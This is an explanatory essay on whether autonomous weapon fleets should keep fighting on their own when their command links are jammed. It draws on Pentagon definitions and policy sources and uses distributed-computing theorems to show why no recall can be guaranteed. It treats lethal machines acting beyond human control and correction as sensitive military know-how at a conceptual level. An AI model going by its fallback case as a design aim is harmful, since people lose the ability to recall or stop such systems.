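# Decentralised autonomous weapons as a fallback when command links fail: the argument and its technical feasibility

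## What happens to a weapon when its command link fails

Armed forces direct drones, robotic vehicles and satellites through command links, the communication channels between a machine and its operators. An enemy can jam or destroy those channels. The machine then does what it was programmed to do when it loses contact, which engineers call its lost-link behaviour. Many drones hover, turn back or land.

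Some strategists and engineers want weapons that do much more. They propose that autonomous satellites, vehicles and directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwave beams that damage their targets) divide up the work among themselves and keep fighting until contact returns. A decentralised fleet like this has no single machine or headquarters in charge. It would operate independently only as a fallback, after the normal, commanded mode had failed. Critics answer that such fleets would be unreliable, fail to coordinate, and attack unintended targets, with no way to call them off.

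### What the link carries and what breaks it

Operators use a small attack drone's command link to fly it, navigate, identify targets and fire. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the link as a "tether". If it breaks, most such drones crash or drift off course. The link carries orders to the drone and sends back pictures, position and status reports. *Lost Link*, a set of civil flight training notes from CFI Notebook, counts the loss of either direction as a lost link. That definition makes sense for weapons too, since an operator who can steer but can't see generally shouldn't fire.

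The command link also lets a human grant and withdraw permission to control the weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) distinguishes the "command entity", always a human with authority over the machine, from the "control entity" that runs it, which may be a person or software. The human authorises the control entity and can later rescind that authorisation. If the link fails, software aboard the machine can keep controlling it, but the human can no longer rescind the authorisation or recall the weapon, which means ordering it to stop or withdraw after it has been activated.

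Command links can fail without enemy action, and CFI Notebook lists interference, faulty equipment, terrain and distance as causes. Distance matters partly because the Earth's curvature blocks the line of sight between two antennas once they are more than roughly 3.6 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres apart, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. If the operator's antenna stands on a 10-metre mast, a drone flying at 100 metres drops below the horizon at about 47 kilometres, and a drone at 20 metres does so at about 27. A drone diving at a distant target therefore tends to lose its link to the operator just before it strikes.

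Relays on aircraft or satellites extend a link beyond the horizon, but they also give an enemy more to attack. *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, a Brookings Institution policy brief (O’Hanlon, 2022), lists jamming, attacks on satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables, cyberattacks on the software inside radios, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion as threats to communications. A strike on headquarters can also cut off command, even if every radio still works, because it may leave nobody with the authority to give orders. A jammed receiver picks up noise, but a machine behind a hill and a machine whose commanders are dead both receive nothing, and no programmer can write a rule that distinguishes these two cases from the silence alone.

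### The command link and the unit-to-unit link

The members of a fleet may also communicate over a unit-to-unit link, which can survive the loss of the command link. O'Hanlon says of human forces that communications inside a small unit may survive an attack even if contact with central authorities suffers. The US Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence was worried enough to examine how a brigade might fight on its own, cut off from higher headquarters for an extended period.

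Shorter links are harder to jam because, in open space and with similar antennas, the power a receiver picks up falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 1 kilometre from a drone can match the signal of an operator 20 kilometres away with one four-hundredth of the operator's power. To match the signal of another drone 200 metres away, the same jammer needs 25 times that drone's power. Jamming can therefore cut a fleet off from headquarters while its drones can still communicate with each other, and the fallback argument applies mostly in these conditions. If the jamming gets stronger or the drones spread further apart, the network splits into groups that cannot reach each other (a partition), and eventually each drone is isolated.

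Autonomy can also be confused with decentralisation. A weapon is autonomous if no operator picks its targets, while a group is decentralised if it has no central controller. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is autonomous, but a single Harpy hunting a radar is not decentralised because it shares the work with no other drone. Even in a large formation, the drones may have no independence. The US Air Force engineer Thomas Enloe points out in *Designing for Doctrine* that in the drone light shows at the Super Bowl and the Olympics, one central system gives every drone its place in the pattern.

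The opposite case is decentralisation without machine autonomy, which armies have practised. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces mission command (*Auftragstaktik* in German) to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted commanders to act on general directives rather than detailed orders. Officers out of contact with headquarters decided for themselves how to achieve its aims, and a person operated every weapon.

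Some modern systems can coordinate among themselves but need a human to approve each attack. The American company Anduril describes its Altius drones as able to track targets and coordinate an attack as a team under one operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. If the company kept that rule after a link failure, the drones could continue to coordinate but could not attack. The fallback needs machines that can both coordinate and attack without an operator, and a successful test of coordination is no evidence that the same machines can pick out targets.

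### Lost-link behaviours, from least freedom to most

The most restrictive option, and the usual one in civil use, is to end the mission. The machine flies home or lands where it is, and some drones can open a parachute or shut off their motors. This suits a reusable aircraft over friendly ground far better than a missile or a satellite, because neither of those has a base to return to.

A drone can also wait for the link to come back. According to the manual for a drone made by the American company Skydio, the aircraft tries to reconnect when it loses its link and starts a timer, which the operator can set in advance. Until the timer runs out, it hovers if a pilot was flying it by hand, or continues its task if it was in the middle of an automated one. It then begins its return. But waiting can also leave a drone stuck. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page for a tactical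 drone, warns that if a pilot pauses the aircraft in mid-flight with the safety trigger off and then loses the link, the aircraft stays on hold and the pilot cannot give it new commands.

A machine may instead carry on with what a person has already decided. By default, the same DeltaQuad drone flies the rest of its planned mission, because crews who use its "stealth" setting expect to lose contact. A weapon can likewise finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives onto its target), could pursue a selected target after losing the data connection.

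A weapon has the most freedom when it can search for new targets after losing its link. The Harpy does so within a narrow class, radars that are transmitting. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 according to Just Security, can reportedly use onboard AI to find, select and attack targets with no operator. Whether such weapons count as fully autonomous depends on the definition. CSIS states that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with the V2U closest, but says a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Those statements can't both be true under the same definition. The first seems to refer to a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, and finds and strikes its target. If selecting and attacking targets without an operator is enough, the Harpy arguably qualified three decades ago.

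These behaviours vary by manufacturer. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project for the research organisation MITRE, examines the difficulty air traffic controllers have in predicting what an aircraft will do once its pilot loses contact with it. A fleet of drones from several manufacturers would have the same problem internally, with one drone returning home while another continues its mission.

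### Where semi-autonomous ends and autonomous begins

The US military distinguishes between a weapon that finishes an attack on a chosen target and one that searches for another. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. It is semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

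A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. A weapon ordered to destroy the column on the north road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to destroy any tank of a given type in the valley is autonomous. Homing missiles that lock on after launch still count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody confirms the lock, if the crew fires them so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

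That reliance weakens as time passes between the human choice and the strike. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may look for them one by one. With a working link, somebody could ask the operator, but a failed link removes that option.

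Link failure also complicates a third category, the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense defines this as a weapon designed to let operators intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, instead classifies weapons by what the operator can do. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for the operator's approval before going further, a supervised one acts unless the operator halts it, and a fully autonomous one acts without the operator being able to watch or intervene in time. Under that scheme, a supervised weapon becomes fully autonomous the moment its link drops, even though its software is unchanged. The department's directive classifies weapons by design, so the label might stay the same. But the directive's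 definition of "failure" includes jamming and degraded communications, and it is hard to see how operators who supervise a weapon only by radio could intervene when the radio link is what has failed.

Under the directive, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as an autonomous weapon system for purposes of approval. The rule therefore covers a fleet that normally waits for humans to choose targets and searches for its own only when the command link fails.

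### The fallback argument and who makes it

Written out in full, the case for a decentralised fleet as a fallback has five premises:

1. In a major war, command links will fail, over wide areas and for long enough to matter.
2. Individual units can sense their surroundings and select targets without an operator.
3. Units can coordinate without a centre, over whatever unit-to-unit links survive.
4. While nobody can correct them, their behaviour stays within their commanders' intent.
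5. Fighting on in this way beats the alternatives, which are hardened or redundant links, or simply stopping.

The argument depends on all five, but its advocates tend to defend one or two at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, gives the briefest version. It says "it is believed" that lethal autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may not work, but doesn't say who believes this. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), supports tighter rules but also accepts that autonomy has genuine value when communications fail. It argues that Congress should legally require a minimum of human involvement.

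Enloe warns against swarms whose members depend on constant updates from one another, because they stop working when the links degrade. He would give each aircraft its own navigation and three rules that programmers first used to imitate flocks of birds: avoid collisions, match neighbours' velocity and stay near them. No aircraft needs to track all the others, so losing a few has little effect on the swarm. He concedes that such a swarm would be less precise, but thinks war is too chaotic for that to matter much. Precision may matter more than he allows, because targeting errors can kill the wrong people, though errors in keeping formation do little harm. The flocking rules do nothing to choose targets.

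Bondar and Mande of CSIS make the fullest recent case on command links and the abilities of individual machines. They want weapons that accept a goal and work out how to achieve it, because electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link. But they support only part of the fallback described above. Their larger recommendation is shared software that fuses intelligence, assigns tasks and tracks thousands of machines at once. That software depends on communications, and unless engineers distribute it across the fleet, it is the kind of centre that decentralisation removes.

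O'Hanlon is the most useful source on alternatives. Engineers can make links harder to break by using laser communication, which works especially well in space because there are no clouds, radios that hop between frequencies, and equipment that switches between whole networks. Using many satellites instead of a few large ones leaves an enemy with no single target worth hitting. He expects these measures to help, but he expects the threats to grow faster. A military could also put the operator closer, so that a local officer with a short-range link directs the fleet if headquarters is lost. This applies mission command to drones, and it keeps a person in charge for as long as that officer survives and stays in range. A more modest fallback would let weapons finish attacks on targets that people had already chosen and then stop. Anyone defending the fifth premise has to show that a fleet finding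 and attacking targets on its own does better than all of these alternatives, not just better than a drone that crashes when its link fails.

### Three objections

The reliability objection challenges the premise that units can sense and select targets alone. Scharre calls automated systems "brittle" because they do exactly what their programmers specified, so they may fail badly in unforeseen situations where a person would have adapted. As systems grow more complex, they have more possible interactions than anyone can test. Scharre grants that the weapons would work under most conditions, but he worries about rare failures, which he regards as inevitable over a long enough time. A defender of the fallback can fairly reply that a mode used for a few hours in one war gives rare failures little time to occur. But a mode used so rarely also builds up almost no experience under real conditions.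 Field trials, wartime use, engineering studies of satellites and directed-energy weapons, and accident records all bear on this premise.

Even if each weapon works perfectly on its own, the group may still fail to coordinate. Two weapons may attack the same target and leave another untouched, or a fleet split into two groups that can't communicate may act on conflicting information about the battle. This is an objection to the third premise, and the first premise strengthens it, because heavier jamming increases the need for a fallback while making it harder for the weapons to share information. Mathematics can establish what coordination is possible when a given amount of communication is lost. Simulations and laboratory tests show how well particular methods perform, and outdoor trials show how much of that performance they keep in the field.

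The objection from unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, challenges the premise about commanders' intent. A fleet can work reliably and coordinate well but still attack the wrong targets. The Department of Defense's safety handbook lists, as one hazard of autonomy, that a system may cause unintended harm to complete its mission. According to Scharre, the damage depends on how hazardous the task is and how long a human takes to step in. An operator who approves each shot can stop a faulty weapon early, but a weapon with no link might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

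Scharre adds that weapons of one type share their faults, which engineers call common-mode failure. Suppose 100 weapons have four shots each and a 1 per cent chance of a fault that misdirects every shot. If the faults are independent, about one weapon fails and fires four misdirected shots. If all 100 run the same flawed software, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1 per cent chance of 400 misdirected shots. The average is four in both cases, but only the shared fault can produce what Scharre calls "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate faster than people can control, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Accident records are the most direct evidence on this premise.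 Precedents show how forces have behaved when nobody could update their orders, wargames show how they might behave, and official rules show how much of this risk governments will accept.

None of the three objections contradicts the claim that links will fail, and analysts can use the wartime record to determine how often and for how long they do. Comparing autonomous fallback with the alternatives is harder, because stopping also has drawbacks. If jamming reliably halts a fleet, a jammer is the cheapest way to defeat it. But if the fleet reliably starts choosing its own targets when jammed, an enemy can trigger this when the nearest vehicles belong to the fleet's own side or to refugees.

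## What mathematics says about coordinating without a centre

The fallback argument assumes that units can coordinate without a centre, using whatever links between them survive. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for databases and computer networks, and have proved that some kinds of coordination are impossible. The proofs apply to every program the machines could run, so faster processors or better AI cannot overcome these limits. But each proof depends on assumptions about clocks, lost messages or faulty machines, and changing one of these assumptions can make an impossible task routine.

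### Two generals and a messenger

In 1978 the database researcher Jim Gray set out the "coordinated attack" problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure the other will too.

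Two generals must attack together or not at all, and any message between them may be lost. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. B realises this and sends an acknowledgement, but B doesn't know whether that arrives, so A has to acknowledge it in turn, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan works, and choose one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrives. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. A plan with one message fewer would therefore also work, which contradicts the choice of plan. The only exception is a plan with no messages, which fails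 because B never hears of the attack.

The proof holds even when every messenger gets through, because the generals have to allow for the possibility that one doesn't. They lack common knowledge of the plan, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the general theorem that a group with unreliable links can have common knowledge of something only if it had it at the beginning.

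Machines can have common knowledge at the beginning, because their designers can load the same information into all of them. If every drone takes off with orders to attack at 06:00, and all of them have good clocks, they can attack together without exchanging messages. But if they try to change the plan over an unreliable link, they can't be certain that every drone has changed it.

If messages are slow but sure to arrive, weaker kinds of coordination become possible, such as acting within a few minutes of each other. Many military tasks don't need even that. If two drones dive on the same radar, one is wasted, but that is a minor loss. The theorem matters most when sending half the fleet is worse than sending none, as in an attack on a ship that can shoot down ten drones but not twenty.

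### One silent failure

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no program can guarantee that a group of units will ever agree on one of two options, such as the north road or the south road, if one unit may stop working without warning and there is no known limit on how long messages take. This holds even without jamming, when every message arrives exactly once.

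They assume that the units have no synchronised clocks and can't use time-outs, so when one goes quiet, the others can't tell whether it is dead or just slow.

The proof follows the group through open states, meaning those in which both outcomes are still possible. At least one starting position must be open. Suppose none were. One starting position always leads north and another always leads south, and changing the units' initial preferences one at a time turns the first into the second. Somewhere along the way, two positions that differ in only one unit's preference would lead to different roads. But if that unit failed before sending a message, the others would receive the same information in both cases and would have to choose the same road.

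Fischer and his co-authors then show that the group can stay undecided. From any open state, some order of events delivers the longest-waiting message and still leaves both roads possible. If this repeats for ever, every message arrives and every unit keeps running, but the group never chooses. It gets stuck because it must allow for a failure that it couldn't detect.

This result concerns whether units reach a decision, not whether the decision is right. Fischer and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out practical solutions. One is to let units make random choices, so that they eventually reach a decision with probability 1. Another is to give them clocks and a rule such as "treat a unit as dead after two seconds of silence".

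Real drones have clocks, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. But the time-out rule can't distinguish a destroyed drone from one whose signal is blocked by a hill, and jamming makes this problem worse. If the fleet waits too long before giving up on a silent drone, a dead drone's target goes unattacked, and if it gives up too soon, two drones attack the same target. A jammed fleet also faces a harder problem than the one in the theorem, which assumes that every message eventually arrives.

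### Acting on old information

When jamming or terrain splits a network into groups, each group has to decide what to do without hearing from the others. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Gilbert and Lynch proved that a network can't have all three properties named in the title. Consistency means that anyone who looks up a fact gets the latest version. Availability means that every working machine answers every request. Partition tolerance means that both of these hold even when the network loses any number of messages.

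Their proof takes a few lines. Suppose the machines are split into two groups and every message between the groups is lost. Someone updates a record in one group, then looks it up in the other. Availability requires the second group to answer, but it hasn't received the update, so it returns the old record. Clocks don't solve this, because they can show that a machine's information might be out of date but can't supply the new information.

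For a fleet, the record might be "the column on the north road is ours". Suppose ten drones on one side of a ridge receive this update, but ten on the other side don't. When the ten without the update reach the column, they can hold fire because they can't check, or they can act on the old record, which lists the column as hostile.

A network can have any two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance, but not all three. Many databases stay consistent by requiring a quorum, often a majority of the machines, to approve each change, so that two separated groups can never both make changes. Under a majority rule, a fleet of 20 needs 11 members in contact to make a decision. If it splits 12 to 8, the group of eight can't make decisions, and if it splits 10 to 10, neither group can. A fallback fleet is meant to keep fighting when its network splits, so it has to choose availability over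 consistency, at least for decisions about whom to attack. Some of its members will therefore sometimes act on old information.

Clocks make it possible to limit how out of date a machine's answers can be. Gilbert and Lynch describe a scheme in which a central machine numbers each update and keeps resending it until every other machine has acknowledged it. Answers may be out of date while messages are being lost, but every machine will have caught up once the network has run without losses for longer than a set time. Because the limit is counted from when the link comes back, it doesn't help a fleet whose link stays down until the battle is over.

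### Units that send false reports

The discussion so far has assumed that no unit sends false information. But a unit with a damaged sensor may send different readings to different neighbours, and an enemy who captures a unit or breaks into its software may make it do so deliberately. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how many such units a group can tolerate. The US Army's ballistic missile defence command helped pay for the work, and one of the paper's examples is a missile defence system whose radars give conflicting readings.

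Lamport and his co-authors proved that, with ordinary messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors, so three members can't cope with one traitor. In a group made up of a commander and two lieutenants, the first lieutenant might hear "attack" from the commander while the second reports having heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Because the commander may be honest, and an honest commander must be obeyed, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who really did hear "retreat" has to retreat. A lying commander can therefore make one honest lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Lamport and his co-authors also show that getting everyone to attack within ten minutes of each other is just as hard as getting them to agree exactly.

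By this formula, a fleet of 20 can survive six traitors. But to pass on a single order, the paper's method uses up to 342 messages if the fleet guards against one traitor, 5,814 for two and about 254 million for six. Lamport and colleagues thought that combining messages would reduce the number, but still expected it to be large. Sending so many messages is difficult over a jammed radio channel.

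Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that the commander is lying. Honest units can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. A captured drone can still sign false messages of its own, but it can't alter messages that others have signed.

That guarantee holds only if honest units can reach each other through honest units, messages arrive within a known time, and clocks are synchronised. Without the time limit and synchronised clocks, units cannot tell a missing message from a late one. According to *Beyond 51% attacks*, an article on blockchains from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, systems tolerate a smaller share of malicious members if their network can be partitioned than if messages always arrive promptly. Signatures therefore protect a fleet best when jamming is light.

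A fleet can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The algorithms ensure that all honest units use the same input, but "The Byzantine Generals Problem" makes clear that the input may be meaningless. If all 20 drones run the same image-recognition software and it mistakes a bus for a tank, every signature will be valid and the vote will be unanimous. Voting can't catch this common-mode failure because all the honest units make the same mistake. Different kinds of sensor would help more than additional voters.

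### Sharing out targets by auction

Most coordination in a fleet is less demanding than a joint attack. The units need to decide who does what, and they can often tolerate an occasional mistake. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents a widely used method in which the units bid for tasks without an auctioneer.

Each unit scores the tasks, for example by how quickly it could reach them, and bids on the one with the highest score. It keeps a list of the highest bid it has received for each task and which unit made it. Neighbours exchange lists and keep the higher bid wherever they differ. When a unit receives a higher bid for its task, it gives up the task and bids on another. If the lists stop changing and the network is connected, every unit has the same list and no task has two owners.

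Choi and colleagues proved that the result is worth at least half of the best possible assignment. The reason is easiest to see when each unit takes one task. Accepting the highest bid first rules out at most two pairings in the best assignment, the one that used the same unit and the one that used the same task, and neither can be worth more than the winning bid. Suppose interceptor A scores 10 against drone X and 9.9 against drone Y, while interceptor B scores 9.9 against X and can't reach Y. The auction assigns X to A and leaves B without a target, for a total of 10. Sending A to Y and B to X would have scored 19.8.

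The guarantee holds only if bids can reach every unit, directly or through other units, and have time to settle. If the network splits, it applies only within each group. When units take on several tasks each, the tasks must also have diminishing value, meaning that taking on one never makes another worth more. Military targets often break this rule. Destroying one of two overlapping radars may achieve almost nothing, while destroying both opens a route. The guarantee also covers only the total score, which will be at least half of the best possible, and not whether the scores are right. If the software gives a refugee convoy a high score, the fleet will send a unit to attack it.

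The auction also has little protection against bad members. Since the highest bid wins, one unit with a faulty scoring program can win task after task without carrying any out. A destroyed unit causes a similar problem, because its winning bid stays on everyone's list. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, deals with destroyed units by letting claims expire. Each simulated drone keeps renewing its claim to a position, and an unrenewed claim loses half its strength every fixed interval and no longer counts after about seven. Horaira proves that a dead drone's claims disappear within a set time, however many messages go missing. An auction-style method given the same expiring claims was at least as reliable.

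Expiry doesn't stop two working drones from claiming the same position while they are out of contact. They resolve the conflict when they next exchange lists. That works well for drones forming a picture in the sky, as Horaira's do, because one of them can move, but it is too late for two interceptors that have already hit the same target.

### Twenty interceptors against twenty drones

Agreement lets defenders stop more drones, as in a simplified example where 20 interceptors face 20 incoming drones, and every interceptor can reach every drone and never misses. If they coordinate so that each takes a different drone, they stop all 20.

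Suppose instead that the 20 interceptors can't communicate and each picks one of the 20 drones at random. The probability that a given interceptor doesn't pick a particular drone is 0.95, so the probability that none of them picks it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. On average, about seven drones get through. Tripling the number of interceptors to 60 cuts the share that gets through to 0.95⁶⁰, about 5 per cent or roughly one drone, which is still slightly worse than 20 interceptors that agree on their targets.

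Suppose jamming splits the 20 interceptors into two groups of ten, with perfect communication within each group but none between them. Both groups carry the same priority list, so both assign their interceptors to the top ten drones. Those drones each get two interceptors, and the other ten get none. Half the attack comes through, which is worse on average than if each interceptor had independently chosen a target at random.

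The groups do badly because they choose targets in the same way. If each group picked its ten targets at random, while still coordinating internally, a drone would escape each group with probability one half and both with probability one quarter, so five would get through on average. The designers could do better by programming interceptor 1 before launch to take the northernmost drone, interceptor 2 the next, and so on. This requires no communication, as long as all the interceptors see the same 20 drones. But if interceptor 5 fails to detect the northernmost drone, its count shifts one place south and it pursues interceptor 6's target, leaving its own uncovered. If an interceptor is destroyed before launch, no other interceptor takes its drone.

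A group of ten can't easily tell which plan to follow. If the missing ten interceptors have been destroyed, it should start at the top of the priority list. If they are intact behind a hill, that is the worst choice. Spare interceptors are a simple way to solve this problem. With 40, split into two groups of 20, each group can cover every drone regardless of what the other does.

Insisting on consistency would be a mistake in this example. Under a majority rule, a 10–10 split would leave both groups waiting for permission while all 20 drones flew past. Hitting a drone twice wastes an interceptor, but missing one may get people killed. For this kind of target-sharing, the impossibility theorems are a weak objection to the fallback, and designers can avoid most of the problem with spare units and sensible default rules. Real interceptors also miss, and how real swarms perform with poor links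 is a separate question for testing.

The calculation changes if some of the 20 objects might be airliners. Every member of the fleet then needs the latest information about what each object is, and neither spare interceptors nor random choices can provide it.

### Why nobody can guarantee a recall

If headquarters discovers that a fleet is attacking the wrong column and orders a recall while the command link is down, the weapons receive nothing. They would also receive nothing if headquarters had no objection and sent no recall. Each weapon's program must therefore do the same thing in both cases. If it keeps fighting when there is no recall, it also keeps fighting when a recall fails to arrive. No protocol can avoid this, because a protocol can only act on what the weapon receives.

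Designers can choose what a weapon does when it receives no signal. If it carries on, an enemy can block a recall, while making it stop renders recall virtually automatic but removes the fallback. "The Byzantine Generals Problem", by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, makes "retreat" the default for lieutenants who receive no order, whereas advocates of the fallback want weapons to carry on.

A recall is easier than the two generals' attack in one respect. The weapon doesn't need to know that headquarters knows it has stopped, so the two sides don't need an endless chain of acknowledgements. One message is enough to stop the weapon, and one reply is enough for headquarters to know it has stopped. But if no reply comes, headquarters can't tell whether the recall was lost, the reply was lost, or the weapon had already been destroyed. If commanders want to send their own troops through the area, they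 need a reply from every weapon they launched, and they won't get one from any that were destroyed.

A ceasefire can bring back the full two generals problem. If each side will switch off its fleet only when it is certain that the other is doing the same, no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can give both sides that certainty.

Surviving links between units improve the odds that a recall gets through. Headquarters may need to reach only one weapon, which can pass the recall on to its neighbours, but if the network has split, the recall reaches only that weapon's group. The weapons also have to reject false recalls, or an enemy could disarm the whole fleet with one transmission. Signatures prevent forgery, but an enemy could still record a genuine signed message and replay it another day, so every order also needs a serial number. Lamport and his co-authors recommend this precaution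 for repeated messages of any kind.

### Is high probability good enough?

Engineers reasonably answer that no real system offers certainty. Banks, for example, move money over networks that lose messages every second. In the lecture slides *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures*, Almeida (2013) divides the ways around the two generals problem into stronger assumptions, such as random message loss or machines that can make random choices, and weaker requirements, such as allowing occasional disagreement.

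This answer is convincing against random losses. Suppose a link loses each message with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If headquarters sends a recall 50 times, the chance that all 50 copies fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. With 100 copies, it is less than 1 in 30,000.

Losses from jamming aren't independent, so a jammer that blocks the first copy of a message will probably block the next 99 too. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an enemy can block the link throughout the period that matters, the chance of failure stays above 5 per cent however many copies headquarters sends. Reliability estimates based on peacetime interference are therefore little use here, because they don't measure the chance that the enemy can keep the link blocked.

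*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies groups that try to act together while an enemy chooses which of their messages are lost. The members exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R, and may flip coins. If the group is sure to attack when everyone is ready and every message arrives, the enemy can always find a pattern of losses that makes the group disagree with probability at least 1/R.

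Their proof uses a chain of R steps to connect a run in which no messages arrive, where a given unit must not attack, to one in which all messages arrive, where it must. At each step some unit can't distinguish the neighbouring runs, so the probability of attacking can't rise by more than the permitted chance of disagreement. Since the probability has to climb from 0 to 1 in R steps, that permitted chance must be at least 1/R.

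An algorithm that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published in 1996 achieves exactly this figure. One unit secretly picks a number between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. Every unit counts how many levels of "I know that you know" it has reached, and at the end it attacks only if that count is at least the secret number. The units' counts never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if their counts differ and the secret number equals the higher count. The enemy can't deliberately arrange this because it doesn't know the number.

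A 1/R risk shrinks much more slowly than the risk from random losses, which falls exponentially, but it can still be made small. If a round takes a hundredth of a second, a fleet can complete 1,000 rounds in ten seconds and reduce the risk of a split attack to 0.1 per cent, which many commanders would accept. But an enemy who learned the secret number, perhaps from a captured drone, could cut the link at the right moment and split the fleet every time.

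Although the algorithm protects the fleet from a split attack, the enemy can more easily prevent a joint attack. If they block all messages from the start, no unit attacks, and if they cut the link halfway through, the attack goes ahead only about half the time.

All these figures assume that the enemy controls every message, which is more than most jammers can manage. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a milder case, in which at least one message gets through in every round. The lower limit on disagreement then shrinks by a factor of three with each round, which leaves room for far better protocols. A fleet could therefore gain much more by preventing the enemy from ever blocking all its messages at once than by repeating them for longer. This supports spending money on hardened links, the main alternative to the fallback.

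A guarantee that holds with high probability works well for sharing out targets and fairly well for joint attacks, but it is weakest for the recall, which an enemy can stop just by keeping the link blocked. The enemy may not even intend this, because a jammer switched on to cut the fleet off from its operators blocks orders to stop as well as orders to attack. In a ceasefire, both sides would want the recall to arrive, and the enemy could help by turning its jammers off if its commanders could still reach the people running them.

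### Limits set before launch

Because no message sent after launch is certain to arrive, the dependable limits are those built into a weapon beforehand. The simplest is an expiry time, after which the weapon stops attacking regardless of what messages it has received. This time is stored in every weapon and known to every commander before launch, so it is common knowledge in the sense that the two generals lacked. Once it has passed, headquarters can send its own troops into the area without waiting for acknowledgements or knowing which weapons were destroyed on the way. Clocks are accurate enough for this, since one that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by less than a tenth of a second after an hour.

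An expiry time limits how long a fleet can keep attacking if a recall fails to reach it. If the limit is two hours and headquarters finds out after 30 minutes that the targets are wrong, the worst case is another 90 minutes of attacks. A fast-moving swarm with plenty of ammunition could use it all in the first ten of those minutes, so the limit may not help.

Headquarters could shorten the time limit and extend it by radio while the link works, with each signed renewal allowing another ten minutes. When the link fails, the fleet fights on for at most ten minutes and then stops. The renewal period is therefore also the longest the fallback can last. Under any protocol, a commander who wants the fleet to keep fighting through six hours of jamming has to accept that it may be beyond recall for that long.

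Limits on area work in a similar way. A weapon that may attack only inside a marked zone can't harm anyone outside it, and commanders can keep their own forces out. But staying within the limit requires an accurate position, and an enemy who jams the command link will often jam or falsify satellite navigation signals too. A drone's battery sets a cruder limit that is harder to tamper with. At 100 kilometres an hour with 30 minutes of battery left, a drone can't get more than 50 kilometres away in still air, and it stops for good when the battery is flat. A satellite with solar panels has no such limit, and a robotic vehicle can park and wait for days, so for these the expiry time depends entirely on software.

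Within the permitted time and area, the weapon still operates without human control. If a bus drives into the area ten minutes after the link fails, the passengers' survival depends on how the weapon classifies the bus from its sensor data, even if the timer and boundary work perfectly.

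## Simulations and laboratory tests of swarms that lose contact

The proofs show what a fleet can guarantee when messages go missing, but not how often a particular design succeeds in practice. Eight studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this, five in simulation and three with real drones. Simulated fleets kept dividing up their work after losing half their members or half their messages, and groups of three to five real drones stayed together without radio contact between them. None of the studies tested whether the machines could tell a correct target from a wrong one, so they are evidence only that units can coordinate without a centre.

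### Filling the gaps that dead drones leave

Horaira developed the expiring claims described earlier for a 2026 simulation study in which drones had to form a star, a heart or another shape, with each drone taking up one position. The simulation included no adversary. The drones had no central command and no count of how many others were still working.

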